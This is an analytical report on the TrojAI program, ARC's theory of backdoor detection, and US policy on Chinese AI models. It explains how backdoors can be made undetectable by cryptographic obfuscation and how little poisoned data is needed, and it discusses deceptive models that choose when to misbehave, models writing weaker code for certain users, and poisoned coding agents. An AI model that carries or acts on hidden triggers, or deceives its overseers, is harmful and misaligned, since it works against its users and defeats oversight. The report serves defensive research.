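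Reese and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that mitigation could be practical and might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. They do not say that it caused the program's turn to mitigation, and they also give a more ordinary reason for that turn, which is that nobody wants to throw away an expensive model. The paper supports mitigation by noise, but its result on further training counts against the many repair methods that retrain a suspect model on clean data.

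TrojAI held its mitigation rounds in 2024, for image classifiers in June and for language models in October. The test team gave each contestant's program a set of models, without revealing which were trojaned, and sometimes a few examples of data. The program returned repaired models, with or without an added filter for incoming data. The testers then ran these on clean and triggered inputs and calculated a score called fidelity:

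fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of the accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 9 percent and accuracy from 80 to 72 percent, the share of attack success removed and the share of accuracy kept are both 0.9, and the fidelity is 0.81. For clean models, which have no attack to remove, the testers set the first share to 1. For language models, they measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

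The research institute SRI International did well in the image round by training a small network to read a classifier's activations and correct them whenever a trigger had distorted them. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. But SRI had trained this network on 288 classifiers from an earlier TrojAI round, half of them trojaned, and a buyer with one unfamiliar model may have no comparable collection to train on.

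The language-model round was much harder. On a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of an entry labeled as an example. Triggers still worked on the best entry's repaired models 66 percent of the time on average. Another entry lowered this rate to about 40 percent, but its models scored 25 percent on MMLU, the same as random guessing among four options. So for language models, TrojAI's own results do little to support the hope that mitigation will succeed where detection fails.

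### A game between attacker and defender

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern static detection, which means determining whether a model has a backdoor. Dynamic detection, as with Anthropic's probes, means determining only whether the current input triggers one. This can be easier because the defender has the input containing the trigger, even if nobody has identified the trigger. ARC published a theory of dynamic detection in 2024. The work was motivated by ARC's analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment, in which the training process corresponds to the attacker.

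The theory takes the form of a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses an original function that answers 0 or 1 to every input. A trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on it but disagrees with the original on only a small share of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. The trigger must be random because an attacker free to choose it could take any two functions that differ on some input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender would have no way of knowing which function was the "original".

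ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if the disagreement rate is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters.

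The defender wins by training several new models to imitate the suspect one on random inputs, a process called distillation, and taking a vote among their outputs. If the suspect model's output on the current input differs from the vote, the defender flags that input.

Suppose the VC dimension is one million, so the disagreement rate has to be well below one in a million. Learning such a function takes about a million examples. If the two functions disagree on one input in a billion, only about one in a thousand samples of that size will contain a disagreement, so the new models almost always learn the original function without the backdoor. If the functions disagree on one input in a thousand, each sample contains about 1,000 disagreements, and no strategy can guarantee the defender a confident win. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch when it activates, though harder to find by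 testing.

The result changes when the defender has to be efficient. Under cryptographic assumptions, ARC proved that an attacker can then hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that can express about as much as a neural network. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only on the trigger, but even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can tell the two apart only negligibly better than by guessing. The construction starts from a function whose outputs look random and changes it at one point. It then hides the change with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without altering what it does. A defender with unlimited computing time could easily detect the backdoor because the circuit contains all the necessary information, but extracting it takes too long.

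### From the game to deceptive alignment

ARC doubts that the distillation strategy would work on a deceptive model, even though such a model would meet the condition in the theorem about unlimited defenders. Misbehavior frequent enough to break the condition would show up during ordinary training, which would remove it. But the strategy relies on random sampling to miss a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Other ways of pushing a model toward simpler or more regular behavior might even favor deception, if planning toward a goal is a more general strategy than the alternatives.

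The impossibility result may not apply to ordinary training either, since that is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically obfuscated circuit. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already hard for people to read. ARC's main hope is that a developer can watch the whole training process. In the game, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two circuits apart, and a record of training might serve the same purpose, though the buyer in TrojAI's scenario has no such record.

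TrojAI also tried distillation. Reese and colleagues describe training several "student" models to imitate a suspect "teacher" and then looking for statistical discrepancies between them, which tended to appear when the teacher was poisoned. They count this test among the most successful methods for cases with little data. Like ARC's test, it relies on the copies failing to pick up the backdoor, but ARC's is for checking a single input rather than the whole model.

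No documented link connects the two groups' work. ARC credits its strategy to the paper *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, and its account of the work does not mention TrojAI. Reese and colleagues name no source when they describe the student models. Researchers had already used distillation to clean backdoored networks, so both groups could easily have arrived at the idea separately.

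### How high scores fit with the proofs

Several TrojAI detectors had perfect or nearly perfect scores, which is consistent with the proofs that a sufficiently skilled attacker can hide some backdoors. The scores measure how often detectors caught the backdoors that TrojAI's testers planted, mostly by poisoning training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expected that backdoors of this kind would usually leave detectable traces. A ROC-AUC of 1.0 against poisoned data is therefore almost no evidence that a detector would catch a backdoor hidden with cryptography. The proofs also don't show that simpler attacks, such as those using stickers on stop signs, are undetectable.

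Many real backdoors probably lie between these extremes. Researchers at Indiana University, one of TrojAI's contractors, studied what makes a backdoor detectable by measuring how much the backdoored model's task differs from the clean model's. In the analysis included in Reese and colleagues' 2026 report, this difference tends to grow if inexact versions of the trigger also work, or if the model behaves differently on inputs without the trigger. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by using an exact trigger and limiting side effects, which requires care but not cryptography.

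Reese and colleagues call the theory of trojans "far from complete". They list "cryptographically secure trojans" among the attacks that future defenses must handle, and consider them especially hard to detect when the defender has few example models to learn from.

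## Trojaned models in government AI security policy

In September 2019, four months after IARPA published its call for TrojAI proposals, former IARPA director Jason Matheny complained that hardly anyone was working on attacks of this kind. He was by then running the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports his remarks to a conference on intelligence and national security. Matheny said engineers had built many AI techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind".

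He warned of three attacks: adversarial examples, trojans, and model inversion, in which an attacker works backward from a model to the data that trained it. He estimated that less than one percent of AI research dealt with these weaknesses and warned that neglecting them would cost billions later. He argued that defense received far too small a share of total spending, though he did not claim that anyone had suffered a trojan attack. Governments have debated ever since how much to do before an attack occurs.

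### TrojAI's advice to organizations

In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues advise organizations to have a dedicated red team or a certifying body test every model before it goes into a critical system. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The report also recommends several layers of defense, because no single safeguard is enough. Organizations should source their data carefully and check a model's provenance (where it came from and who has changed it). Once the model is running, they should filter its inputs and outputs, secure the computers around it, and monitor it for odd behavior.

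Much of this is ordinary good security practice, and only the testing depends on anything like TrojAI's detectors. This limited reliance seems sensible given how the detectors performed. In February 2024 the program manager, Kristopher Reese, was still fairly hopeful. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) quotes him as saying that attackers could plant trojans "with relative ease", but that the program was proving the problem was not unsolvable. The final report, two years later, describes large language models as a "security crisis".

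Reese also hoped that the research would lead to commercial products. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an interview from the program's last weeks, he said he wanted an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, named after the American company that tests electrical goods for safety. Government buyers could then check a vendor's model before paying for it. For models already in use, he wanted something like antivirus software or a firewall, since an intruder could tamper with a model long after it passed inspection. He thought some of the research teams might start companies, but wasn't sure.

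Reese mentioned only one outside user, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. He said its researchers used TrojAI's public data to develop a kind of firewall for models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error.

A testing lab for AI models would have a harder job than one that checks kettles against a written standard, because no known test can certify that a model is free of backdoors. The lab could still certify something narrower, such as that a named set of detectors had found no backdoor, or that the weights were identical to the ones the developer released. Buyers would have to understand that the detector results give little assurance that a model has no backdoor.

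### What governments have asked for

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess AI systems from rival countries and named backdoors as one thing to look for. CAISI is part of NIST, which had run TrojAI's tests, but the plan does not mention TrojAI.

CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, compared the models' skill and cost with those of American ones. It also measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on them or use prompts to get past their safeguards, and how often their answers repeated Chinese government narratives. It did not include a search for backdoors. A hijacking test shows whether a model will follow malicious instructions it encounters during a task, and it would reveal a trojan only if the testers happened to include the trigger.

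On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the longest recent statement of the American case against Chinese models. Their report covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Over seven months, the committees asked why American companies were adopting Chinese ones, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

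The committees' chairmen compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

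One of the report's five findings, that the behavior and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", is close to TrojAI's premise. But neither the list of findings nor the opening of the foreword mentions backdoors or TrojAI. In those pages, the chairmen instead describe Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and selling at a loss with state support. They also warn about what the models can openly do, noting that NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

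Their example of harm already done comes from South Korea, where an attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. The model did what its user wanted, so the break-ins are evidence of misuse rather than of sabotage by a trojan, which works against the user.

The recommendations include building an American alternative and sharing information about threats. Another group of recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", resembles TrojAI's advice on provenance. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

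The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already imposed a narrower ban. In July 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, though it did not publish the order until October, as Nagle reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). DHS acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the notice cites a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and "affiliated evidence". The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, but it exempts national security systems and lets agencies ask for exceptions.

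The department's concerns included data protection and the risk of malware, as Woollacott reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Neither concern is about trojans in TrojAI's sense, since data protection is about where a user's information goes, and malware is harmful code that can do damage even if nobody has tampered with the model's training. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over similar concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

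Some members of Congress want to go further. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, promotes his No Adversarial AI Act in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The act would ban federal systems from using any model from a "foreign adversary". He accuses DeepSeek of helping the Chinese Communist Party to spy, steal and evade chip export controls. A separate, softer bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

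None of these arguments requires a known backdoor. A government worried about espionage or dependence can reasonably restrict a supplier without testing its models for one, so such a restriction is not evidence that the models contain trojans.

### The search for real attacks

As part of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues looked for real trojans by trying the program's detection methods on models from public repositories, the websites where developers share models. They found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and they state that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild".

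This is reassuring about crude trojans like those TrojAI's testers planted, at least if many people had been uploading them. It is much less reassuring about careful ones, because many of the detectors were weaker on unfamiliar models, and a public repository contains many of those. An attacker who followed the published research could also have tested a trojan against TrojAI's methods before releasing it.

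The attacks caught so far were simpler. Reese and colleagues mention the discovery of about 100 models on the repository Hugging Face that carried malicious code but no hidden trigger. Spammers tried to shift Gmail's filter gradually until it accepted their messages. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of one of its models. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers posted a tampered model under a lookalike name to get people to download it.

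Experiments suggest that planting something subtler would require poisoning only a small share of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who tried four attacks on the text that a language model first learns from. Three of the attacks survived later safety training when 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned. The simplest, which makes the model useless when triggered, survived with only 0.001 percent poisoned, though that is still ten million words in a training set of a trillion.

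An attacker has several ways to get such text into a training set. Large training datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired, so an attacker can buy one and change what it serves. The security company Wiz found another route when it broke into shared systems at SAP and Hugging Face, where weak separation between customers could have let an intruder alter other people's models. Wiz reported the flaws so they could be fixed. These cases show that attackers have had opportunities, but not that anyone used them.

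After TrojAI's report came out in January 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) described further suspicious behavior. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model that writes software, produced less secure code for an American organization than for a Chinese one. When the request came from a US defense contractor, the code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. If 100 of every 1,000 programs would otherwise have been vulnerable, about 119 would be.

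That looks a little like a backdoor triggered by the customer's nationality, and a buyer would be unlikely to notice the harm. But the effect is weak compared with that of TrojAI's official language-model trojans, which worked nearly every time. A saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny. A model can also learn a difference like this from ordinary data, as TrojAI's satellite-image classifier did with the time of day. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to tell whether it came from sabotage or ordinary data.

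Another Qwen model tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) replayed the moment 64 times to investigate. Replays can show how often a behavior recurs and what triggers it, but they are less useful for determining intent, because a planted behavior and an accidental one can produce the same upload.

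*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft security researchers, discusses how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to turn coding agents against their users, for example by running the attacker's code on the victim's machine. TrojAI's first trojans made a classifier misread a picture, which could cause harm only if another system acted on the mistake. A coding agent can act on its own, so the same kind of tampering can do damage directly.

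### Acting before anyone has seen an attack

Unused trojans would mostly go unnoticed, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Reese and colleagues add that attackers' incentives will grow as AI takes over work in critical infrastructure and finance. The Huawei comparison gives another reason to act quickly, because removing a technology gets more expensive the longer people have been building on it.

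These are good arguments, but they would justify almost any precaution against almost any invisible threat, so much depends on the precaution's drawbacks. Provenance records and monitoring are fairly easy to defend because they also help against malicious code and stolen credentials, which are known problems. They would be worth having even if nobody ever planted a trojan. A ban has greater drawbacks. The House Homeland Security Committee itself found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and performance.

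The more basic objection to banning models by origin is that the ban does not involve testing them, so it would block a clean Chinese model and allow an American one that learned from poisoned web pages. Reese and colleagues warn that commercial models are also vulnerable, and that employees with legitimate access can plant triggers more easily than outsiders.

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable support the case for judging models by their origin. If a skilled developer can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection will find, the buyer has to trust the developer, and which government the developer answers to matters a great deal. Origin is a crude guide to that, but buyers can use it when they have no detector. It does not help them identify poisoning that the developer failed to notice, or changes that someone made after release.

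A ban also requires agencies to know which models they are using. This is fairly easy when a product has DeepSeek's name on it, but much harder when another company's software contains a renamed model derived from DeepSeek's, which the DHS order also covers. To carry out the ban, agencies would need the provenance records that TrojAI recommended.

Testing could work alongside such rules. CAISI is already assigned to do it, and could run trojan detectors on the most widely used open-weight models and publish the results. A positive result would be worth investigating, but a clean one would mean much less, because Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters among the gaps in TrojAI's work, and many of the models that now worry Congress are far bigger.
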